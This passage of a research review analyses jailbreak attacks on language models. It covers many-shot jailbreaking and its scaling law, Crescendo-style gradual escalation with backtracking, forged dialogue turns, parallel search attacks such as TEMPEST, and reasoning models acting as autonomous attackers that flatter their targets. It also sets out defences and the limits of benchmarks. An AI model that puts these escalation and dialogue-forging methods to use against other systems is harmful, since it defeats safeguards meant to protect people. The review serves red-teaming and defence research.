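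Suppose C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is zero. With one example, the harmful answer has a probability of e^(−4), or about 2%. The probability rises to 37% with 16 examples and 78% with 256.

Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked on requests for violent or deceptive content with five examples, but worked consistently with 256. Attempts to make the model insult its user succeeded 50% of the time with about eight examples and more than 90% of the time with 256. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave psychopathic answers on a personality test after about 128 examples. Success was still rising in prompts of about 70,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The developers have since replaced all five models, so these figures don't describe current ones.

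The examples didn't have to match the topic of the request if they were varied enough. Examples of discriminatory content alone didn't get the model to comply with requests about deception, but a mix of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. An attacker can therefore ask for something without having similar material. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were also more vulnerable. They had a higher α and needed fewer examples to reach the same success probability, because they were better at in-context learning generally.

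In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted how two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, internally represented one harmful request as examples were added to the prompt. With one example, the request's representation lay among those of requests the models treat as harmful. With 16, it lay among those of harmless requests, and intermediate numbers of examples moved it progressively from the first group toward the second. They interpret this shift as a temporary form of fine-tuning on harmful data. Their derivation depends on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so the explanation is less well established than the shift.

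### Why the slope matters more than the starting point

If K is ignored, the power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. The same happened when they trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. The trained models were safer against short prompts, but each further example helped the attacker as much as before.

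In the example above, a defence that doubles C to 8 cuts the one-example probability from 2% to 0.03%, which would look like a success in a short test. But the attacker can still reach 78% by using 1,024 examples instead of 256. Halving α instead leaves the one-example probability at 2% but raises the number of examples needed to reach 78% to about 65,000. If α is zero, adding examples doesn't help the attacker. Raising K would also work, since it caps the probability however long the prompt is.

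A higher intercept may be enough protection if the model accepts only short prompts. However, Anil and colleagues lowered it again by combining the attack with a second jailbreak, which reduced the number of examples they needed.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had more success in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks that ended in a refusal, which made the slope much flatter or removed it. Before the training, prompts with 48 examples led to inappropriate answers in 21% to 46% of cases on three sets of harmful requests, and in at least 96% of cases when the aim was to make the model insult the user. Afterwards the rate was 4% or less on all four tests. The model could still learn a harmless pattern from examples in the prompt, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before.

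Ackerman and Panickssery also tested input sanitization, in which the provider strips out the special markers that separate user and assistant turns, so the attacker has to make up substitutes. Sanitization alone almost eliminated successful attacks on the three harmful sets, but the model still gave insults in more than half of cases. They think their fine-tuning worked better than Anthropic's because half of their training attacks used made-up markers. Without those examples, the model didn't learn to resist attacks unlike the ones in its training.

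The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ackerman and Panickssery used one small model and at most 48 examples, so the slope could become steeper again in longer prompts. The slope was not flat after training on one dataset, and they project that jailbreaks would start to work at around 256 examples. They also suspect that sanitization helped partly because the small model didn't understand the made-up markers, which a stronger model might read correctly.

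### Defences that change the prompt

A provider can also add text to the prompt before the model reads it, and the text's position seems to matter a great deal. When Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals before a 205-example attack, its success rate on requests about deception fell only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position directly by adding one harmful request and a refusal at different points in the prompt. Many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the attacker's request. The model refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. The defence adds only about 0.05 seconds per query and relies on control over the end of the prompt, which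 the provider always has. However, these results come from existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about the added refusal might write examples that prepare the model to ignore it.

### Newer models and contrary results

Published tests of many-shot jailbreaking on recent models seem scarce, and the success rates are much lower than in 2024. In Chen and colleagues' tests, success against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose with the number of examples but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. Success against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 10%. The paper labels these last two figures as 32-example results, but it gives the same label to open-model figures that it elsewhere reports at 64 and 256, so the number of examples is uncertain. Attacks carried out through real conversations with the same two models succeeded on 36% to 89% of HarmBench goals. All four models now have successors.

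More examples don't always make the attack more successful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, success against Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 examples. *PANDAS* (2025), which improves the attack by adding affirmations and choosing the examples more carefully, also found no consistent gain from more examples on models of about 8 billion parameters. The paper suggests that small models may make poor use of long prompts, or that developers may have trained them against attacks of a particular length.

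Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 50 clearly harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. It depended mainly on the prompt's total length rather than on whether the prompt contained 128, 512 or 2,048 examples.

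The content of the examples mattered little. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless placeholder text often did too. In-context learning of harmful behaviour can't explain this. It does fit the results for a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, which harmful examples made more vulnerable and harmless ones barely affected. Instruction training seems to have reduced the model's vulnerability to harmful examples but made it vulnerable to long prompts even when the examples are harmless.

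Most of these filler prompts also began with a role-play instruction telling the model that its safety rules were off. When the instruction was an ordinary one, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The results therefore show that length can make another jailbreak more effective, but they are much weaker evidence that length is dangerous by itself.

Kim and colleagues also found that on Llama-3.1-8B, the log-likelihood of the harmful answer rose steadily as they added examples, yet the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near zero over most of the range. This can happen because the log-likelihood of a long answer is the sum over all its tokens. If the negative log-likelihood falls from 500 to 400, the answer has become e^100 times more likely, but the model will still almost never write it. Log-likelihood can show a trend before any attack succeeds, but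 a tester still has to sample answers to find the ASR.

### Searching for a better invented dialogue

A short invented dialogue can also weaken refusals if the attacker chooses it well. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice with an evolutionary search. For each goal, an attacker model writes a dialogue that makes the final request look like the next step in work already under way, such as finding out why an experiment failed. The target receives the whole dialogue as one query, and a judge scores its answer from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). The attacker model then receives some earlier dialogues, with their scores and the judge's reasons, and writes another. The search stops at a score of 5 or after 100 attempts.

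The table gives the share of 50 HarmBench goals reached within each number of attempts. The first figure counts scores of 4 or 5, and the second counts only 5. (The paper calls these ASR@4 and ASR@5, where the number is the score and not the number of attempts.)

| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120B | 40% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 90% / 72% |
| gpt-oss:20B | 76% / 48% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 90% |
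| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 36% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |

gpt-oss:120B, an open model from OpenAI, would have looked far safer in a test of ten attempts than it did after 100. Under the stricter standard, its success rate was still climbing quickly, from 46% after 50 attempts to 72% after 100, although Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues describe it as approaching saturation at 100. Under the looser standard, unreached goals fell from 30 after ten attempts to 13 after 50 and five after 100. A power law fitted to the first two figures predicts about nine after 100. The faster fall may mean that the search was learning from its failures, though a difference of four goals is small.

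The success rates may be too high, because the judge was gpt-oss:120B, itself one of the targets, and no human checked its scores.

To see whether the dialogue format mattered, the team sent the same content in other forms. Averaged over the four models, 97.5% of goals scored at least 4 when the content came as separate user and assistant turns, compared with 73.5% when it was all in one user message. The gap was much wider for a score of 5, at 90% and 29%. When the team sent only the final request, 37.5% of goals scored at least 4 and 9% scored 5. The wording therefore accounts for much of the effect, but invented assistant turns make the answers considerably more harmful. The dialogue results almost match those of the search itself, so the test probably used dialogues that the search had already selected for working in that format. This makes the size of the gap uncertain.

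The team also took 40 dialogues that had scored 5 against gpt-oss:120B and sent them unchanged to closed models. The share that scored at least 4 was 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models resisted these dialogues better, but a search aimed at them directly might find others that work.

### Does an agent's working history have the same effect?

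An agent that has worked for hours also has a long context, full of instructions, tool calls and results. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether length alone changes an agent's refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after each task. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

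Random filler placed after the task affected each model differently. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing most requests at every length tested.

Long contexts also made the agents worse at their work, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so even if it stopped refusing, it could do little for an attacker. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying because its refusals dipped slightly with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, and its scores on harmful tasks rose.

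None of this filler was a real working history, and no published test seems to have measured how one affects refusals. It might weaken them, because an agent's history consists largely of an assistant doing what it was told, much like the harmless examples that weakened Llama models in Kim and colleagues' tests. Anil and colleagues speculated that an agent could learn from rewards in its environment to override its safety training, and that an attacker could hide harmful examples in a document the agent reads. But an attacker who plants a document controls only tool results, which developers train models to treat differently from their own replies. If the provider strips out forged turn markers, the planted dialogue reaches the agent as quoted text, which was the weaker format in the *ContextualJailbreak* comparison.

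## How gradual escalation works and when it succeeds

An invented dialogue works best when the attacker can forge the target's replies. An attacker who can't do that can instead hold a real conversation, starting harmlessly and moving towards the forbidden request in small steps, so that the target writes the helpful replies itself. The best-known version of this method is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) at Microsoft described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, published at USENIX Security in 2025.

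### The steps of the attack

The attacker first asks a general question about the subject, such as its history or people's views on it. The target would probably refuse a direct request, but it answers this question informatively, which puts relevant text into the conversation in the target's own words.

In each later message, the attacker picks something from the last reply and asks for a little more, perhaps further detail, a different format or a stronger tone. The attacker can refer to earlier text with a word like "that", and so may never name the forbidden content. A filter that reads only the attacker's messages then has little to detect.

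Russinovich and colleagues measured how much the earlier messages matter in a three-message conversation that led Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The last request had a 99.9% chance of success after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% without the first. When they kept both messages but named the word in the last request instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1%. These differences are very large, but they come from one mild goal on a model that Meta has since replaced, and the percentages are based on the probability of the answer's first word rather than on complete answers.

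The researchers also fed the target's previous reply back to it one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose as the text grew, and it still reached about 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. The build-up of related text seems to matter more than any particular phrase.

If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the exchange and tries a different message, which Russinovich and colleagues call backtracking. The attacker keeps a record of what failed. Without backtracking, attempts to get one piece of political misinformation from GPT-4 still succeeded every time, but an extremist manifesto became hard to obtain. Allowing 20 rounds instead of ten made up for only part of the loss.

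The attacker also needs a rule for when to stop. In most automated versions, a judge scores every reply, and the conversation ends when a score passes a threshold or the turns run out.

### Crescendo's original results

The automated version of Crescendo used GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages. Before writing each one, GPT-4 received the target's last reply, a summary of its earlier replies and the judge's scores. Russinovich and colleagues made ten attempts at each goal, and each attempt allowed up to ten rounds and ten deletions of refused messages. In their published algorithm, a refused message uses up a round, so an attempt takes at most ten queries.

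Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts against GPT-4 on 50 goals from AdvBench, an early set of harmful requests, and at least one attempt succeeded for 98% of the goals. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 37.0% of attempts and on 86% of goals against GPT-4, although the researchers had to use fewer examples than its inventors recommend and took them from a different source. On 100 HarmBench goals, Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of attempts and on 91% of goals. The researchers then achieved the other nine goals by hand, so the automated results understate what a skilled person could do.

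GPT-4 was the attacker, the target and the judge in these tests. A second GPT-4 judge checked the first judge's reasoning, because the first sometimes found that an answer fulfilled the request but still did not rate it a success. The researchers manually reviewed only the highest-scoring answers.

Few of the conversations needed to be long. The team tried 15 other goals on each of five models and recorded the fastest success in ten attempts at each combination. The fastest success took three turns or fewer in 62 of the 75 combinations, and only three combinations had no success. A typical success would take longer. In some cases the fastest success came on the first turn, so no escalation was needed.

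The attack also depends on adapting to the target. When the team took the attacker's messages from successful conversations with one model and replayed them against another, the attack still achieved most goals, but less often than with a fresh conversation. On the two hardest goals, the success rate dropped to nearly zero. This is unsurprising, since many of the replayed messages referred to replies the new target had never written.

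The developers have since replaced all of these targets, but the method has kept working on later defences. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tests it on a model with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts producing harmful text. Earlier work found that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average against this defence. Automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns and ten deletions each, succeeded 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from different goals and judges, and the automated judge sometimes made mistakes, but these problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

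### The chance of success on each turn

To judge whether a longer conversation would have helped, a tester needs the chance of success on each turn, not just the overall success rate. Let $h_t$ be the share of conversations that succeed on turn $t$, out of those that had not already succeeded. If 20 of 100 conversations succeed on the first turn and 8 more succeed on the second, then $h_1$ is 20% and $h_2$ is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

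A conversation fails if it fails on every turn, so the attack success rate within T turns is

$$\text{ASR within }T\text{ turns}=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

This formula resembles the one for repeated attempts at a single goal, but it doesn't require the turns to be independent, because each $h_t$ is already conditional on the earlier turns having failed. It does require every conversation to stay in the count until it succeeds or reaches turn $T$. If the attacker gives up early, the conversation counts as a failure on the remaining turns.

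The table compares a conversation whose chance stays at 10% with one whose chance starts higher and then drops.

| Turn | Constant chance | ASR so far | Falling chance | ASR so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 5% | 32% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 1% | 34% |

The second attack would rank higher in a test that stopped after three turns, but the first would be ahead by turn five. By turn ten, the first would reach 65%, while the second would reach only 37% if its chance of success stayed at 1% per turn.

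The value of $h_t$ can fall even if no conversation becomes less likely to succeed on its next turn. Suppose that half of the goals have a 40% chance of success on every turn, and the other half have a 2% chance. Then $h_t$ starts at 21% and falls to 16%, 12%, 9% and 7% over the next four turns, because the easy goals tend to succeed early and leave mostly hard ones. The same thing happens when an attacker makes many fresh attempts.

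With gradual escalation, $h_t$ may also rise at first. The opening message usually asks for nothing forbidden, so the attack is unlikely to succeed on that turn. The chance of success grows as the requests get closer to the attacker's goal.

### When success arrives

The largest recent set of Crescendo conversations comes from *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), which ran 7,525 automated attacks on four open models. Each attack could take up to eight turns and delete up to two exchanges, which did not count as turns. The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 48% on gpt-oss-120B to 81% on Qwen2.5-7B. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average. gpt-oss-120B was also the only judge, and the study did not check how much the results depended on that choice.

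Their counts make it possible to estimate $h_t$. Failed attacks always ran to the eighth turn, so the 4,599 conversations (61% of the total) that ended before the sixth must all have succeeded. Of the 2,926 that reached a sixth turn, 21.9% eventually succeeded. The average chance of success was therefore about 17% per turn over the first five turns and 8% over the last three. A test with a five-turn limit would have missed about one success in eight.

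Only a small part of the drop comes from attacks succeeding earlier against weaker models. If the chance of success had been constant on each of the four models, the differences between them would have lowered the average only from about 14% to 13%. The rest of the drop could come from easy goals succeeding first, from attackers using up their two deletions, or from conversations becoming less effective as they went on. The published counts can't separate these explanations or show how much further the success rate would have risen with more turns. If the chance had stayed at 8%, another eight turns would have brought the total to about 84%, but the chance might well have kept falling.

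Ozmen and Majumdar tested whether the path of a conversation can be used to predict early that an attack will succeed. They represented each message as a point in a mathematical space of word use or meaning, and trained classifiers on features such as how far the conversation had moved through that space. A classifier ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99.1% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, mostly because failed attacks were always eight turns long. The figure fell to between 65% and 70% when they used only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long. With only the first two turns it was 61%, compared with 49% for Llama Guard 4, a classifier that detects harmful content.

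The paper presents the classifier as a possible early warning system. However, every conversation in the data was an attack, so the classifier learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The experiments don't show whether it could tell an attack from an ordinary conversation, which a provider would need it to do.

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that success came much earlier. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model, which had a list of 40 persuasion techniques and up to five turns. Before each message, the attacker assessed the target's last reply and chose a technique. They divided the reward for a success by the turn number, so a success on turn one was worth five times as much as one on turn five. The median successful turn was the first on all four targets, and the mean was between 1.20 and 1.37.

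The per-turn chances below follow from the cumulative success rates on 543 goals per target.

| Target | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | ASR by turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 34% | 7% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 67% | 23% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 44% | 6% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 76% | 28% | 94% |

The second turn helped the attacker a lot on Mistral-7B, where it was more likely to succeed than the first, even though the first had already achieved the easiest goals. A third turn helped somewhat on two of the models. Turns four and five together raised the success rate by less than one percentage point on every model.

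The attacker's training reward partly explains the timing. When Feng, Wu and colleagues removed the bonus for early success, the attacker succeeded later, and its average success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. The targets were small models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the final verdicts, so the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

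The trained attacker rarely used gradual escalation, so this is not strong evidence about it either. Storytelling and logical argument produced most of the successes. A group of techniques based on commitment and relationships, which includes making a small request before a larger one, accounted for 7.8% of successes on Mistral-7B and no more than 2.5% on the other models.

### Comparing dialogues of different lengths

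Another way to study conversation length is to write dialogues of several lengths in advance. For *SafeMT*, a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) wrote dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns for each of 2,000 harmful requests. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which now have successors.

| Form of the request | Average ASR, 17 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
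|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| Two turns | 33% | 36% | 32% |
| Four turns | 44% | 47% | 34% |
| Six turns | 45% | 49% | 36% |
| Eight turns | 49% | 51% | 43% |

The largest increases came early, as in the other studies, but these figures are not cumulative. The six-turn dialogue doesn't continue the four-turn one, so a request could succeed at two and eight turns but fail at four and six. On five of the models, the success rate was lower at six turns than at four, which is impossible for a cumulative rate. The results therefore can't be used to calculate $h_t$.

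The jump from a single prompt to two turns also overstates the effect of length. The dialogues used jailbreak techniques, such as role play and inserted examples of harmful answers, that the single prompts apparently lacked. Zhu and colleagues also chose many of the requests because three models had refused them as single prompts, and two of those models were among the 17 tested. Such requests will tend to look safer as single prompts than in any other form.

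The comparison between two and eight turns is fairer because all of those dialogues used the same techniques. But other models wrote both sides of the dialogues, and the researchers edited out refusals, so a real target might have refused partway through. This makes *SafeMT* closer to the invented dialogues of the previous section than to Crescendo. The judge's standard was also broad enough to count financial advice as unsafe if the model didn't add that it was not professional advice. The success rate in that category was above 65% on every model.

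### Searching several conversations at once

TEMPEST, an attack from 2025, runs several conversations with the target in parallel. An attacker model opens them with different approaches, such as a fictional setting or a claim to be doing research. After each turn, it drops the least promising conversations and continues the others, changing its approach according to the kind of refusal it gets. Gradual escalation is one of the seven strategies it can use.

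*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) tested the attack on ten models, with 100 goals per model and up to six conversations of five turns for each goal. The attack succeeded on 83.9% of goals overall, counting only answers that got the highest harm score.

| Target | Goals reached | Queries to the target per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3 |
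| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 78% | 80 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 73% | 80 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28 |

Mistral Large 3 complied on the first turn for almost every goal, so its 100% attack success rate is not evidence about long conversations. For the more resistant models, the published figures don't show on which turn the attacks succeeded. Young reports an average of 17.2 turns to a successful jailbreak on Kimi K2 Thinking, which is impossible in a five-turn conversation. The figure matches the total number of stored turns divided by all 100 goals, including the 58 that the attack never reached.

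Attack success was 97% on Kimi K2 but 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Young attributes the difference to extended reasoning. This is plausible because a model that thinks first has more opportunity to notice where a conversation is heading. But the comparison covers only one pair, and Moonshot AI released the two as separate models, so differences in their training could also have contributed.

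The search also sent Kimi K2 Thinking fewer queries per goal than the gpt-oss models (28 compared with 80), even though it failed more often on Kimi K2 Thinking. It may have ended unpromising conversations with that model sooner. With 80 queries per goal, the search might have reached more than 42% of the goals on Kimi K2 Thinking.

DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge, and one of the targets. Young compared its verdicts with those of Llama Guard 3 on 500 conversations, and the two agreed 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek was stricter, flagging 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard passed, while the reverse happened 32 times. Since a harmful answer counts as a success for the attacker, the reported success rates are probably somewhat too high.

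Extended reasoning doesn't protect against every attack. Young notes that H-CoT, which manipulates the reasoning a model shows to its user, cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Young also describes a defence called ProAct, which returns harmless text that resembles a successful jailbreak so that the attacker stops too soon. ProAct reportedly cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks to below 5%, but Young did not test it against TEMPEST.

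### Reasoning models as attackers

TEMPEST and the automated version of Crescendo both rely on extra software to judge replies during the attack and discard exchanges that go badly. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025, later published in *Nature Communications*) tested whether a reasoning model could run the whole attack from a single set of instructions. Four attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets, using a set of 70 harmful requests. Every conversation began with a greeting, and the attacker planned the rest in reasoning that the target couldn't see.

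The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got an answer with the maximum harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the success rate per conversation or against any single target.

The results for individual targets are more informative, although they still count the best result from four attackers. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to two of the 70 requests (2.86%). The rate was 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. These models have all been superseded, but the rates vary so much that an average across targets would be a poor guide to any one of them.

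The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got the maximum score against at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Rapport-building and flattery appeared in 84.75% of the attackers' messages, but they were evidently not enough without some ability to keep to a plan.

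The attackers also differed in when they stopped, which affected the harm scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped asking for harmful material once they had obtained some, so their average harm scores fell later in the conversation. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, and its scores stayed high or kept rising. A falling average score is not evidence that $h_t$ was falling, because the average includes conversations in which the attack had already succeeded.

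As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each request directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, the least resistant target, gave a maximally harmful answer only 4.28% of the time. But they sent each direct request only once, while the four attackers together could send a target up to 40 messages about the same request. The difference between 4.28% and 90% therefore reflects both the conversation and the many more tries, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with equal numbers of messages.

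## Whether longer conversations beat fresh attempts at equal budget

A conversation gives the attacker more tries, feedback to learn from, and a target with its own earlier replies in context. Published comparisons usually compare a whole conversation with one single-turn query, so they can't show which of these caused the difference in attack success.

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The attacker model, Grok-3-mini, rewrites a harmful request to look legitimate. If the target refuses, the attacker uses the refusal to revise the request and tries again in the same conversation. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 35% with one turn and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues credit the attacker's adaptation and a gradual weakening of the target's defences. But each turn was also a full attempt, so the longer attack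 had up to five times as many queries.

If every goal had the same 35% chance of success per attempt, five independent fresh attempts would reach 88% of the goals, and the conversation would have added nothing. But fresh attempts do best when all goals are equally hard. If the success chances instead followed a Beta distribution with the same average (α = 0.7, β = 1.3), five fresh attempts would reach only 69%, and the other 17 points would have to come from the conversation or the feedback. A test with five single-turn attempts per goal would have settled this.

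Other comparisons are even less equal. *M2S* (2025) compares multi-turn attacks by people, which had an ASR above 70% on HarmBench, with automated single-turn attacks, which stayed in single digits against strong defences. The attackers differed in skill and effort as well as in the number of turns. Those results date from 2024, and automated attackers have since exceeded 70% on several open models.

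### Twenty queries, divided in different ways

An attacker with twenty queries per goal can make twenty attempts of one turn, four of five turns, one of twenty, or anything in between. Let $h_t$ again be the chance of success on turn t, but this time for one particular goal. With conversations of T turns, the chance of reaching the goal within twenty queries is

$$1-\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\right]^{20/T}.$$

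The table applies this to three invented goals. On the first, every turn has a 5% chance of success. On the second, the chance rises from 1% to 3%, 8% and 12%, stays at 12% for one more turn, then drops to 3% for all later turns. On the third, it starts at 8% and falls to 4%, 2% and then 1%.

| Attempts × turns | Constant chance | Chance builds up | Chance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 64% | 18% | 81% |
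| 10 × 2 | 64% | 33% | 71% |
| 5 × 4 | 64% | 72% | 54% |
| 4 × 5 | 64% | 78% | 48% |
| 2 × 10 | 64% | 65% | 35% |
| 1 × 20 | 64% | 57% | 27% |

The best conversation length depends on how the chance of success changes from turn to turn. The attacker should continue only if the next turn is more likely to succeed than the average query in the conversation so far, because the same query could instead start a new conversation. On the second goal, the average success rate is 7.3% per query after five turns, but the sixth turn has only a 3% chance, so the attacker should start again.

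A tester can't determine the best conversation length from an $h_t$ averaged over many goals. That average falls as the easy goals drop out, and a fresh attempt at one of the remaining hard goals would also have a low chance of success. Determining the best length requires repeated conversations about the same goal, which few studies report.

### How much extra searching explains

In *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also grades how useful the answers are. They concluded that multi-turn attacks do about as well as resampling a single-turn attack several times, after accounting for the attacker's ability to learn from refusals. That qualification matters because an attacker can also learn from refusals while opening a new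 conversation for every query.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on their search budgets. They reran five attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. They then allowed at most three retries per turn, no restarts and ten interactions in total. Besides Crescendo, they tested these attacks:

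- CoA (Chain of Attack) moves towards the goal in steps of related meaning and can backtrack repeatedly.
- ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people or things connected with it, and can switch to another one.
- FITD (Foot-in-the-Door) starts with small requests and increases them.
- XTeaming has several models plan the attack, and restarts with a new plan if one fails.

The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, when the budget shrank.

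| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | +5.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −3.2 |
| CoA | −12.0 | −35.2 | −13.2 | −20.8 |
| ActorBreaker | −34.0 | −20.1 | −35.9 | −27.0 |
| FITD | −7.5 | −5.7 | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| XTeaming | −16.2 | −24.8 | −20.8 | −31.3 |

ActorBreaker and XTeaming evidently owed much of their success to restarting, which amounts to making several attempts. With a smaller budget, XTeaming's attack success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo did about as well with ten interactions as with its original budget, so restarts don't explain its success. But the comparison included no single-turn attack, and ten fresh queries might have done as well as Crescendo's ten interactions.

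The results in the table depend partly on the judges, because each attack used its own, and those of CoA and FITD were lenient. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues counted only successes that all three of their judges accepted, FITD's ASR against GPT-4o under the small budget fell from 79.3% to 17.6%. Its apparent stability is therefore weak evidence about real attacks.

Comparing the two budgets under this stricter rule changes the result for CoA as well. Its average loss shrinks from 20 points to 6, so most of what its extra interactions bought was answers that other judges rejected. The average loss is still about 17 points for both XTeaming and ActorBreaker, whose restarts produced genuine successes. (The strict figures may understate what the attacks could do, because a lenient judge can stop them too early.)

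Zhang, Wei and colleagues also compared two ways of varying complete attack runs. XTeaming gave each run a different plan, while Crescendo kept one general strategy and relied on random sampling to vary the messages. Crescendo reached a high attack success rate within the first few runs, and XTeaming eventually caught up. Repeating one good conversational attack produced enough variety between attempts, much as random spelling changes did in Best-of-N jailbreaking.

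### Evidence that conversation adds something

Several results are hard to explain by extra tries alone. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same goals, though not with equal numbers of queries. The table shows the share of HarmBench goals each attack reached in one attempt, which could last up to five turns for multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack is another name for ActorBreaker.

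| Attack | Form | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Single-turn | 46% | 34% | 3% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| TRACE | Multi-turn, trained against the target | 88% | 80% | 83% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, beat both untrained multi-turn attacks on the two easier models. On gpt-oss-20b it almost always failed, while ActorAttack reached 41% of the goals. Five independent attempts with AutoDAN-Turbo would have reached at most 17%, so a modest difference in queries can't explain the gap. Multi-turn attacks may therefore have their largest advantage on models that recognise a harmful request when it is made in a single message. TRACE, He and colleagues' own attacker, did best on every model, but it had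 trained on the model it was attacking, so its lead doesn't measure the value of conversation.

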